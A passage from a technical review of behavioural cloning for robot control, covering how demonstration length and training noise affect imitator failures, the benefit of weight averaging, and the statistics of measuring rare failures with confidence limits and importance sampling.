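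The analysis only partly applies to cloning. Longer recordings help in linear regression largely because they average out noise in the recorded answers, and a deterministic expert has no such noise. In the analysis, the learner's predictions also do not affect the next state, so the result covers errors on the expert's trajectories but not compounding error.

No published cloning experiment appears to vary the number n and length H of demonstrations while keeping the total nH fixed and testing every imitator for the same number of steps. The Walker2d results of Foster and colleagues come close. Since regret fell with n and hardly changed with H, 100 demonstrations of 50 steps should give a lower regret than 10 of 500, although both contain 5,000 steps. But the imitator trained on 50-step demonstrations was tested for only 50 steps.

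Seo and colleagues tested which part of a long demonstration matters. They took 50 steps from each of 100 Walker2d recordings and varied where most of those steps came from. Each dataset also contained the first step of every recording and one complete recording. They did the same with 100 recordings of Hopper, a one-legged figure, and 250 of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The table gives the average score of ordinary cloning over five repetitions, where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

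| Steps taken | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 61.5 | 72.7 | 31.0 |
| Evenly spread | 29.0 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Mostly late | 8.1 | 2.4 | 26.8 |

An imitator that stumbles at the start never uses what it learned about steady walking, which may explain the large differences in the first two tasks. Longer demonstrations also give the start less weight in the training loss. The first 100 steps make up 10% of a 1,000-step recording but only 1% of a 10,000-step one. All of these imitators performed far below the expert, so their scores may not show which steps matter for the rare failures of a near-expert imitator.

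*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in reinforcement learning between the number and length of recorded trajectory segments in each training batch. When the batch size was fixed, using longer segments left room for fewer of them, and performance fell in some environments. Longer segments consistently improved performance when their number stayed the same. The method learns from rewards, so this is only indirect evidence about cloning.

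Some demonstrations are long because the person was slow. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, studied a simulated task in which a robot arm places a square nut on a rod. Demonstrations by inexperienced operators lasted 1.93 times as long as those by experienced ones. A policy trained on the inexperienced operators' demonstrations needed 1.55 times as many to succeed equally often within 25 seconds, or about three times as much recording time. The operators differed in skill as well as speed, so length alone may not explain the difference.

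Training software can also give long demonstrations extra weight. The standard sampler in this study drew short sequences from all recorded positions, so when a dataset had equal numbers of demonstrations from faster and slower operators, 66% of the sequences came from the slower ones. This mixed dataset needed about 15% more demonstrations than predicted from the separate results for the two groups. The excess was still 14% when Guo and colleagues drew every demonstration equally often, so the extra weight was not the main cause.

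### Failures per run and failures per hour

A slow policy can look unreliable if the test ends too soon. Guo and colleagues' imitators trained on 100 demonstrations from experienced operators succeeded in 55% of runs within 25 seconds and 57% within 100 seconds. Those trained on 100 demonstrations from inexperienced operators succeeded in 35% and 52%. The longer limit reduced the gap from 20 percentage points to 5, but the imitators of inexperienced operators were slower and still achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of execution time. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting success at several time limits, or the number of successes per unit of time.

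One policy can fail less often per run than another but more often per hour. Suppose one robot arm takes 20 seconds per run and fails in 1% of runs, while another takes 60 seconds and fails in 1.5%. The faster arm does 180 runs an hour, so it fails 1.8 times an hour, compared with 0.9 times for the slower one. The rate per run matters more if each failure spoils a product, but if a technician has to restart the arm, the hourly rate determines how much of the technician's time it takes.

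For policies that run continuously, the ranking can also depend on run length. Suppose walker A falls in 1% of runs, always within the first few seconds, while walker B has no such early failures but falls at a constant rate of 0.02 times per hour.

| Length of run | A, falls per run | B, falls per run | A, falls per hour | B, falls per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1% | 0.03% | 0.6 | 0.02 |
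| 10 hours | 1% | 18% | 0.001 | 0.02 |

B is much safer than A in short runs and much less safe in long ones. More demonstrations of the start of a run would help A, while B probably needs more examples of whatever disturbs it later.

Growing errors produce another pattern. In the earlier example of an unstable imitator, a tilt of 0.001 degrees takes about 189 steps to reach 10 degrees. If the walker falls at that angle, it never falls in a 150-step test but always falls in a 250-step test. An engineer can tell these patterns apart by recording when each fall happens in runs as long as the intended use.

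## How much of the failure comes from training noise and not from missing data?

With few demonstrations, missing data causes nearly all of an imitator's shortfall. With a few hundred, random noise in training becomes the larger cause on at least one standard task, until the final stage of training suppresses it. A few training updates can change whether the network walks or falls without changing how well it predicts the expert's actions.

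The noise comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network. Each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of recorded state-action pairs, and the learning rate sets the step's size. A different batch would give a slightly different step, so the weights keep jittering until the learning rate reaches zero.

### Large swings in return at a nearly constant loss

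The main experiment, in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), predates most of the theory in the earlier sections. Block, Foster and colleagues made cloning as easy as they could. They trained a Walker2d expert by reinforcement learning for 3 million steps and made it deterministic. They recorded 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and used 900 to train imitators and 100 for validation. The main imitator had four layers of 1,024 units and the expert had two layers of 128, so the imitator could represent the expert.

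The researchers saved a checkpoint (a copy of the current weights) every 5,000 updates and ran it from the same 20 starting states. For one stretch of 10,000 updates, they tested the weights after every update. The return varied by more than half of its maximum between neighbouring updates, while the cloning loss varied by less than 1% of its range. The simulator and the policies were deterministic and the starting states were fixed, so only the change in weights can explain the difference in return on those 20 runs.

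Block and colleagues also tested about 40,000 policies around each of two checkpoints, moving the weights in small steps along two gradient directions, each taken from a random batch. The loss changed almost linearly across this grid, but the return changed abruptly, with good and bad policies next to each other. The walker that Young and Pugeault tested was similarly sensitive to its starting posture.

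When Block and colleagues supplied fresh demonstrations at every update, the average return over the middle half of training was 96% of the expert's, compared with 95% for 900 demonstrations. Unlimited data therefore removed only about one point of the five-point shortfall. Return also still swung between checkpoints, with the best and worst in that period 53 percentage points apart.

A better fit did not reliably help either. A six-layer network reached a final loss of 0.015 but averaged 89% of the expert's return in mid-training, while a two-layer network of the same width averaged 98% with a final loss of 0.021. Common ways to prevent overfitting, such as randomly switching off units during training, did not remove the swings and sometimes made them worse.

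### How the noise grows

Block and colleagues call the effect gradient variance amplification. The random part of each update barely changes the predicted actions, but the closed loop can magnify that change over a rollout. They illustrate this with a linear system where the penalty at each step is the squared distance from the target.

In a simple numerical example, a deviation x starts at 1, and the expert multiplies it by 0.99 at every step. One imitator responds to x slightly too strongly and another responds too weakly by the same amount.

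| Policy | Multiplier | Total squared action error on the expert's states | Total cost over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.99 | 0 | 50 |
| Response too strong | 0.97 | 0.02 | 17 |
| Response too weak | 1.01 | 0.02 | 22 billion |

The two imitators have identical losses, but one does better than the expert while the other's deviation grows about 21,000-fold. If training noise moves the weights back and forth between them, the return changes enormously without any change in the loss.

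Block and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the expert's multiplier is 1 − a and the imitator's response is wrong by s per unit of x, with s greater than a. The total squared action error on the expert's states is at most of order Hs², where H is the number of steps, but the worst-case extra cost is at least of order

H × exp(cH(s − a)),

where c is a positive constant. They propose as a working hypothesis that SGD on the walker keeps wandering between policies that amplify errors and policies that do not. The theorem shows that this can happen, but it doesn't prove that it is what happens in the walker.

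Noise does little harm if the imitator's response is accurate enough. When the expert's loop is at least marginally stable and the response error is below about 1/H, the extra cost grows at most as a power of H. Block and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional linear system near the edge of stability. Both a linear imitator and a small neural network copied the expert accurately enough to avoid the swings.

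### A cliff in the reward

Walking also involves abrupt changes, because a foot either catches the body's weight or doesn't. Block and colleagues represent this with a "cliff" model that has a single step and, in its simplest form, a single weight θ. The best value of the weight is μ, and the training loss is ½(θ − μ)². The reward is

−(θ − μ)² if |θ − μ| ≤ m, and −C otherwise,

where m is the distance to the cliff and C is a large penalty.

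Suppose each training example is the correct value μ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a constant learning rate η, the weight settles into a scatter around μ with a variance of about η/2. If η is 0.01, the standard deviation of the weight is about 0.07. If the cliff is at m = 0.05, meaning 0.05 from μ in either direction, the weight is past it after about 48% of updates, although the average loss is only 0.0025. Every update uses a new example, and the average of all the examples would get arbitrarily close to μ, so the scatter comes from the learning rate and not from a shortage of data.

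The problem also has a moving version, a simulated spring whose run ends if the spring passes a fixed point. When the imitator was trained with a large constant learning rate, its return varied widely and was almost unrelated to its loss.

### Averaging the weights

An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it after each training step:

averaged weights ← (1 − γ) × averaged weights + γ × current weights.

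A smaller γ makes the average cover more updates. With γ = 0.0001, it covers roughly the last 10,000. Training doesn't change, and the engineer deploys the averaged copy.

In the cliff model, averaging reduces the variance from about η/2 to about γ/2 when γ is much smaller than η. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.0004, the standard deviation falls from 0.07 to 0.014. The averaged weight is over the cliff about 0.03% of the time, compared with 48% for the unaveraged weight.

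Two other methods are meant to reduce the same noise. A falling learning rate makes each step smaller, and a larger batch averages more examples before each step. The default training already reduced the learning rate steadily to zero, so Block and colleagues tried a steeper, cubic decay. The table gives the average return over the middle half of training, as a percentage of the expert's return, and the gap between the best and worst checkpoints, in percentage points. All figures are medians over three training runs. The second network is a transformer, which also takes the previous 32 time steps as input.

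| Method | Four-layer network: average | Gap | Transformer: average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95 | 19 | 84 | 56 |
| Cubic learning-rate decay | 99 | 17 | 97 | 31 |
| Batch 16 times larger | 98 | 13 | 93 | 43 |
| Weight averaging | 100 | 3 | 98 | 10 |

Part of each gap comes from testing only 20 starts, so the averages are the better evidence. A smaller learning rate slows down training, and a batch 16 times larger needs 16 times as much computation per update. Very small learning rates and very large batches can also make a network generalise worse. Weight averaging mostly avoids these drawbacks.

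Larger batches help because they reduce every source of gradient noise. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* measured these sources in a large robot policy that, like a diffusion policy, builds its actions from random numbers. The choice of observations in the batch contributed 42% of the gradient's variance, random alterations to the observations 38%, and the random numbers 21%. Drawing more random numbers for each observation reduces only the last of these.

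Weight averaging lags because the average still contains old weights from before the network had learned the task. This is probably why Block and colleagues' method failed when they updated the average only once every 50 or 100 steps. In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) correct the average by adding back a fraction of the weights' change since averaging began. In a simplified mathematical model, an ideal form of this correction gives the smallest error possible for an unbiased estimate. The practical version beat ordinary averaging when they fine-tuned language models. They conjecture that it would also help in imitation learning, but did not test this.

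### Missing data and training noise on Walker2d

Block and colleagues repeated the Walker2d experiment with smaller datasets. The table shows their results for the four-layer network, with returns as a fraction of the expert's. The last column shows the share of the mid-training shortfall that averaging the weights removes, a figure that is not in their paper.

| Demonstrations | Final validation loss | Final return | Mid-training average | With averaged weights | Share of shortfall removed |
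|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.062 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 40% |
| 200 | 0.023 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 65% |
| 500 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 88% |

With 10 demonstrations, averaging makes almost no difference, because they are too few for the network to learn to walk well. The gain is largest with 100 demonstrations, at 14 percentage points. With 500, it shrinks to seven points, but the imitator was only losing eight in mid-training. More data therefore seems to make the policy less sensitive to training noise, as well as filling gaps in its training data.

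The share only roughly measures the damage done by noise, because averaging may also help the network generalise. It is also based on average return, which can hide rare falls. A policy with a final return of 1.00 over 20 rollouts could still fail several per cent of the time.

The final returns of 1.00 depend on the learning rate falling to zero. When Block and colleagues kept it constant, the final return was 0.60 with 200 demonstrations and 0.89 with 500. Averaging the weights raised these returns to 0.85 and 0.98. The learning-rate schedule alone can therefore change the final return by 0.40 for the same number of demonstrations.

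The loss falls slowly over the same range. Block and colleagues don't report a rate, but one can be calculated from the two ends of their table. Between 10 and 500 demonstrations, the data grows 50-fold and the loss falls by a factor of 4.7. That gives

log(4.7) / log(50) ≈ 0.40,

so the validation loss falls roughly as n^(−0.40), where n is the number of demonstrations. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take about 330 times as much data. The decline also slows along the way, from an exponent of about 0.45 at the start to 0.27 between 200 and 500 demonstrations.

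Training itself probably explains some of this slowing, because the loss still ended at 0.014 with unlimited fresh data. Subtracting 0.014 as an assumed floor leaves a remainder that falls roughly as n^(−0.7), although rounding in the published figures makes this exponent uncertain. The return doesn't follow either curve closely. From 100 to 200 demonstrations, the loss fell by less than a quarter while the final shortfall went from 20% to about zero.

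### Differences between tasks and starting states

The swings were much smaller for some simulated bodies than for others. The next table shows Block and colleagues' results for the four-layer network with the full dataset, again as percentages of the expert's return.

| Task | Mid-training average | Gap between best and worst checkpoints | Average with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 87 | 37 | 93 |
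| HalfCheetah | 39 | 29 | 42 |
| Ant | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Humanoid | 99 | 3 | 100 |

The humanoid has far more joints than the walker, so the number of dimensions does not predict how severe the problem is. The HalfCheetah imitator's best checkpoint reached only 67% of the expert's return, and averaging helped little, so training noise was not its main problem.

Block and colleagues conclude that averaging never hurt. Some final scores were slightly lower with averaging, such as 0.96 instead of 1.00 on the walker with 200 demonstrations and 0.54 instead of 0.60 on HalfCheetah, but with so few runs these differences may be due to chance.

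They also plotted the walker's 20 starting states separately and found that none was much harder than the others. The same start could lead to a good run at one checkpoint and a bad run at the next. Missing data would instead produce consistent failures, since a policy that has never seen ice should keep failing on ice. These results do not rule out rare hard starts, which a set of 20 could easily miss.

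The effects of missing data and training noise are not fully separable, however. In a small, informal test, Block and colleagues found that injecting noise during data collection seemed to reduce the swings considerably. Adding noise to the recorded data afterwards did not reduce them, and it often lowered the return.

### Later evidence, mostly from robot arms

No published study appears to have repeated the Walker2d experiment in full since 2023. Block and colleagues mention independent checks by Daniel Pfrommer, who found the effect harmless for a simulated quadcopter but more harmful for a policy that learned to push an object into place. More recent work on robot arms shows that networks with nearly equal action errors can succeed at very different rates, although the reason is often less clear.

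*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested a low-cost arm on putting a ball in a basket. Four copies of SmolVLA, a small pretrained robot model, were trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. Each copy was run ten times, and the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of those runs, yet the copies' errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%. Copies of another model, ACT, trained with different seeds, differed no more than chance would explain.

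Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a checkpoint's success rate. A companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), found that the same checkpoint tested twice differed by two successes in ten on average. A gap between 2 and 3 successes is therefore not evidence of a real difference, but a gap between 2 and 10 is hard to dismiss.

Larger tests show similar results. *WorldToken* (2026) compared two training seeds in each of 25 settings. Relative to the mean, the action error never differed by more than 2.3%, while the success rate differed by up to 25%. The median difference in success was only 1.7%, less than the typical variation across three tests of the same network, so most pairs of seeds were indistinguishable, but a few differed widely. In *TAVIS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that control their own gaze, the average success of three training runs of one policy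 ranged from 23.8% to 38.8% with a fixed camera, and from 46.7% to 54.6% with a camera on the robot's head.

A new seed changes the order of the data and, for networks trained from scratch, the initial weights, as well as how the weights fluctuate late in training. These comparisons therefore measure the total effect of randomness in training, and gradient variance amplification may be only part of that effect.

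Checkpoints from a single training run can differ too. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a robot model that succeeded in 81.4% of trials after 110,000 updates and 85.8% after 130,000, with ten trials per task. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports much steadier results, with success on simulated household tasks staying between 96.47% and 97.40% from 30,000 to 50,000 updates. That range is less than one percentage point, but the worst checkpoint failed about a third more often than the best (3.5% compared with 2.6%). Some or all of that difference may be test noise.

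The evidence for weight averaging is weaker on real arms than in the simulated walker. Cowling compared 11 pairs of models, each with one model trained with averaging and one without. Averaging made no clear difference for two policies, which already used a shrinking learning rate. For a third, the averaged models started moving in 12 of 20 runs and the others in 2 of 20. That result comes from only two pairs, trained separately and tested on different days, so Cowling does not attribute it to averaging.

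### Overfitting is a different training effect

Some failures that appear during training are not caused by noise. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) ran policies several times from each starting condition and measured both the average success rate and the share of conditions in which at least one of k attempts succeeded. On simulated tasks with 100 or 200 demonstrations each, the second measure peaked earlier for large k and then fell, while the average kept rising or levelled off.

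Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of runs from nine tenths of the starting conditions and in 30% of runs from the rest, for an average of 88.5%. Further training raises the first rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero. The average rises to 90%, but the policy now always fails from a tenth of the starting conditions.

Sun and colleagues trace the loss to overfitting. They trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and compared the actions they predicted in the same new situations. The predictions first became more alike, then drifted apart as each policy fitted its own demonstrations more closely. Averaging weights over recent updates might not prevent this, since the overfitting continues across those updates. On a real robot that pushed a block, a checkpoint saved after 46 passes through the data succeeded 10 percentage points more often than the final one, saved after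 200.

These results differ from Block and colleagues' finding that no start was especially hard. The walker always started in nearly the same posture and had 900 demonstrations, whereas the arms had fewer demonstrations and the object positions varied. Training noise may therefore cause most failures when the data covers the task well, while overfitting may cause most of them when some conditions are sparsely covered.

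### Failure curves that mix data and training

A failure rate measured on one checkpoint depends on both the data and chance variation in the training run. This can distort a learning curve considerably. In Block and colleagues' results for 200 and 500 demonstrations, the same data produce three different curves. The mid-training shortfall falls from 20% to 8%, which matches a 1/n curve exactly. With averaged weights, it falls from 7% to about 1%, which is closer to 1/n². At the final checkpoint, it is about zero for both dataset sizes, so no slope can be measured.

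Random variation between training runs can be enough to give a wrong estimate of how quickly the failure rate falls with dataset size, n. Suppose the true rate falls as 1/n, but each run typically ends up with about twice or half the expected rate. If an engineer trains one network at each of two dataset sizes, ten times apart, the estimated exponent will typically differ from the true value of 1 by about 0.43, so the result could easily look like 1/√n. Training with five seeds at each size and averaging the failure rates on a logarithmic scale reduces the typical error to about 0.19. These figures leave out test noise, which adds to the error.

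*RoboManipBaselines* (2025) found that success often did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations and sometimes fell. It suggests that a modest number of demonstrations may be enough and that the greater variety in larger datasets does not always help. Differences between training runs might also explain this pattern.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss does not solve the problem, because a policy can lower this loss by reducing deviations it would have recovered from anyway (*RACE*, 2026). The curve of failure rate against dataset size is more reliable with several training seeds at each size, weights averaged within each run, and a test checkpoint chosen in advance.

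The length of training also needs a fixed rule. Cowling used the same number of updates for every dataset, so a model with 200 demonstrations saw each recorded moment about 17 times less often than one with 12. If success stops rising as demonstrations are added, the cause may be too little training on the larger datasets. Using a fixed number of passes through the data instead gives larger datasets more updates, so a rise in success may come partly from the extra training. Training each network until its success rate stops improving would avoid both problems, but it requires many more test runs.

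## How many test runs does it take to measure a rare failure?

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure. Tests on physical robots usually have 10 to 60 runs per setting, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*

### Confidence limits when failures are few

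If a policy fails with probability p, then m independent runs contain no failure with probability (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials and uses it to choose the number of patients in advance. The table applies the limit to policies and adds the chance that an unreliable policy completes the test without a failure.

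| Test runs | Upper limit if none fails | Chance of a clean test at a 1% failure rate | At a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically 0 | 5% |

If k runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. To show a rate below 0.1%, an engineer needs about 4,740 runs if one fails and about 6,290 if two fail.

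The usual error bar, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m) with the measured rate as p, doesn't work here because its width shrinks to zero when no run fails, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out. That paper recommends the Wilson interval, a simple correction. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) prefer the Clopper–Pearson interval for certifying control policies, because its true confidence is never below the stated level. They also count a run as failed if it misses its goal, so a policy can't appear safe just because its runs end early.

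All these limits require independent runs. In a deterministic simulator, 50 runs of a deterministic walker from the same starting state are identical, so they count as one run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly points out that when testing a claim about how a robot hand handles unfamiliar objects, the sample size is the number of objects, however often the robot grasps each one.

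Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than setting a limit on it. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number needed for a typical relative error r:

m = (1 − p) / (p × r²).

Measuring a failure rate of 0.1% with a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 runs, which contain about 100 failures. When failures are rare, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so the number of failures matters more than the number of runs.

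### Comparing two policies

The usual formula for the number of runs of each policy is

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For success rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 353 runs per policy, close to the 356 that Gao and colleagues quote. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, it gives about 4,700, and for 0.1% and 0.05%, about 47,000.

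Running both policies from the same starting states can reduce the number of runs needed. If the better policy fails only from starting states where the worse one also fails, about 1,600 pairs of runs are enough to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. If the two policies fail from unrelated starting states, pairing saves almost no runs.

Adding runs until a difference appears invalidates an ordinary statistical test, just as repeated checks invalidate a fixed limit on the missing mass. Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test that allows repeated checks and needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to partial credit for unfinished tasks and reports needing up to 70% fewer trials than tests of fixed size. Partial credit probably helps less with rare falls, because two walkers that complete nearly every run also have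 nearly equal partial scores.

### What published curves can show

A published return of 1.00, as a fraction of the expert's, may have been rounded up from an average as low as 0.995. If good runs match the expert, that average allows five failures per 1,000 runs when failed runs earn nothing, or 50 when each earns 90% of the expert's return. This is true even if the average comes from a million runs. A small test adds sampling error. Block and colleagues measured their Walker2d returns from 20 starting states, and 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 139 per 1,000.

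Small tests also hide the shape of a learning curve. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% with 100 demonstrations, 1% with 1,000 and 0.1% with 10,000, and a study tests each imitator 50 times. The expected numbers of failures are 5, 0.5 and 0.05, so the study will probably see no failures at either 1,000 or 10,000 demonstrations. If the true rate instead stopped falling at 1%, 37% of such studies would still see no failures at either point.

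### Why validation loss is a weak substitute

Snyder and colleagues describe the imitation loss as a surrogate for task success. It is a poor surrogate when failures are rare, because it gives little weight to rare situations and none to states the expert never visits. A held-out set of 100 demonstrations also has only a 9.5% chance of including a situation that occurs in one run in 1,000.

The validation loss also can't show how fast failures decline as it falls. In the earlier illustrative model of error growth, the failure probability is proportional to the squared action error raised to the power b/2, where b describes how rare large amplifications are. Halving the squared error then reduces failures by 29% if b is 1 and by 75% if b is 4. An engineer would have to count failures to estimate b. Validation loss is still useful for detecting a network that has not learned the task.

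### Importance sampling

Testing a policy mostly in difficult conditions produces more failures per run, but the raw failure rate is then too high. Importance sampling corrects it by weighting each run. Let P(x) be the probability of a starting condition x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the test, known as the proposal. Let c(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate from m runs is

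(1/m) × Σ w(x) c(x), with w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

The expected contribution of one run is

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × c(x) = Σ P(x) c(x) = p,

where the sum is over all possible conditions. Q(x) cancels, so the estimate is unbiased for any proposal that gives some probability to every condition in which the policy can fail.

Suppose that one start in 1,000 is icy, and that a walker falls on 10% of icy starts and never on others. Its true failure rate is 0.01%. An engineer makes half of 1,000 test runs icy and expects 50 falls. Each fall gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so 50 falls give an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.01%, which matches the true rate. The typical relative error is about 14%. Ordinary testing would need about 526,000 runs to be as accurate.

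Now suppose the walker also always falls on loose gravel, a condition the engineer has not thought of and that occurs in one start in 10,000. The true failure rate is then 0.02%. If the non-icy half of the test reflects normal conditions, about 95% of such tests include no gravel, and the estimate stays near 0.01%. In most of the other 5%, one fall on gravel, with a weight of about 2, raises the estimate to about 0.21%. The average over many tests is correct, but nearly every individual test is wrong by a factor of two or more. If the proposal excludes gravel, the estimate is always too low.

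Repeating a test may not reveal that its estimate is wrong. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) tested a mathematical problem with three separate failure regions, one of them easy to overlook. In the rarest case, an existing method's estimates varied by only 7% between 50 repetitions, but their average was 24% off. A sampling distribution that drew extreme conditions more often reduced the error to 8%, although its estimates varied more, by 15%. Other methods combine several sampling distributions to cover different kinds of failure. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) adds a training term that pushes these distributions apart.

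A simpler precaution is to draw some of the runs from normal conditions. If a fraction a comes from the difficult conditions, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − a). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use such a mixture in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. Binomial limits don't apply to weighted runs, so they derive an upper limit on the failure rate from the largest possible weight and the measured variance. In a million runs of a simulated quadrotor with a failure rate of about 1.37%, their limit was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling.

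Long runs with a new disturbance at every step are harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at all its steps. Over 1,000 steps, a 1% difference at each step can multiply to a factor of about 21,000, so a few runs may dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reduces this problem by training a network to choose each disturbance according to the current state. Its estimates were more accurate than those of the alternatives on four simulated systems.

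### Learning where failures lie

An engineer who doesn't know which conditions are difficult can train a second network to predict them. Uesato and colleagues did this for their simulated humanoid, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes after nearly 300,000 episodes of training. The finished agent fell too rarely to supply examples, so they trained the predictor on falls by earlier, weaker versions. The predictor took the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration as inputs, and output the probability of a fall.

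Each round of the search drew 10,000 starting poses and ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and the rounds continued until the agent fell. The median over five agents was 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The search took about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

They also used the predictor f to estimate the failure rate by importance sampling. They selected each pose with probability proportional to √f, so a pose with four times the predicted risk was twice as likely to be tested. This method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the true rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, whereas random testing needed 510,000. Only the relative risks matter, so a predictor that overstates every risk tenfold selects the same mix of poses.

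The humanoid learned by reinforcement learning with some demonstrations, not by behavioural cloning. Cloning produces no rollouts during training, so an engineer would have to separately run weaker imitators, such as ones trained on fewer demonstrations. Uesato and colleagues assume that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one. This assumption is doubtful for imitators that fail because of missing data, since a larger dataset fills some gaps and leaves others.

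Old failures can mislead in reinforcement learning too. For one of the five humanoids, none of the poses that had caused falls during training did so in the finished agent. *DreamTest* (2026), which predicts failures with a learned model of the environment, therefore reruns recorded failures with the final agent and counts only new ones as discoveries. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the most difficult tasks and, if they produce no failures, spreads its tests evenly over the remaining conditions. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that guiding sampling with a score raises the chance of a failure if and only if failures score higher than other runs.

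Engineers have begun to use such searches outside simple benchmarks. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for simulated collisions of a commercial self-driving truck system and grouped them by the pattern of noise that caused them. Replaying a typical pattern reproduced the failure in the same scenario and in similar ones. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits the camera images of robots trained by imitation, for example to change the lighting, and predicts, without running the robots, how much their performance will drop. Neither kind of search gives a failure rate by itself, since 100 discovered failures may all be extremely unlikely in normal use.

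### Measuring how failures decline with more demonstrations

To measure how the failure rate falls with the number of demonstrations n, an engineer needs to train imitators on several dataset sizes and run each one enough times to observe failures. The next table gives a plan for an imitator that fails in 4% of runs with 250 demonstrations, assuming the rate falls as 1/n and the expert never fails.

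| Demonstrations | Expected failure rate | Runs needed for 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4% | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.25% | 20,000 |
| 16,000 | 0.0625% | 80,000 |

At one minute per run, the last row alone would occupy a physical robot for 56 days, so this design mainly suits simulators.

The engineer then fits

failure rate = c × n^(−β),

which is a straight line with slope −β on logarithmic axes. The fit should choose c and β to make the observed failure counts most probable under the binomial distribution. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the measured rates would have to leave out any size with no failures, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This would make the decline look slower than it is.

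Each size also needs several imitators, each with its own random seed and sample of demonstrations. Suppose, as before, that chance in training typically doubles or halves an imitator's failure rate. With five imitators per size and the runs divided equally between them, the typical error in β is about 0.11. A plain binomial fit would give an error of only 0.05, because it treats all runs at one size as independent even though many come from the same imitator. Resampling whole imitators instead of single runs gives a more realistic estimate of the error.

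It is therefore often better to train more imitators than to do more runs. With ten imitators at each dataset size and 20 failures expected per size, the error in β is about 0.10, and the total number of runs drops from 106,250 to 42,500. Importance sampling could reduce the number of runs further, but the engineer would have to check the proposal distribution at every size, because the remaining failures may occur in different conditions as the dataset grows.

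The expert needs testing too. If it fails in 0.1% of runs, the imitators' total failure rates in the last two rows become 0.35% and about 0.16%. The exponent between them is 0.55, so a 1/n decline in the excess over the expert's failure rate looks almost like 1/√n. Adding the expert's measured failure rate to the fitted formula corrects this.

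## How do failure rates fall with data on real robots and in driving?

In most published experiments, the failure rate falls more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations collected in the same setting, and it often levels off while the policy still fails in 5% to 15% of runs. Demonstrations with new rooms, objects or traffic situations usually help more than additional demonstrations with familiar ones. No published study appears to have measured how quickly failures decline when the failure rate is near 1%. Success rates can obscure progress, since a rise from 90% to 95% looks small but halves the failures.

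### More demonstrations in the same setting

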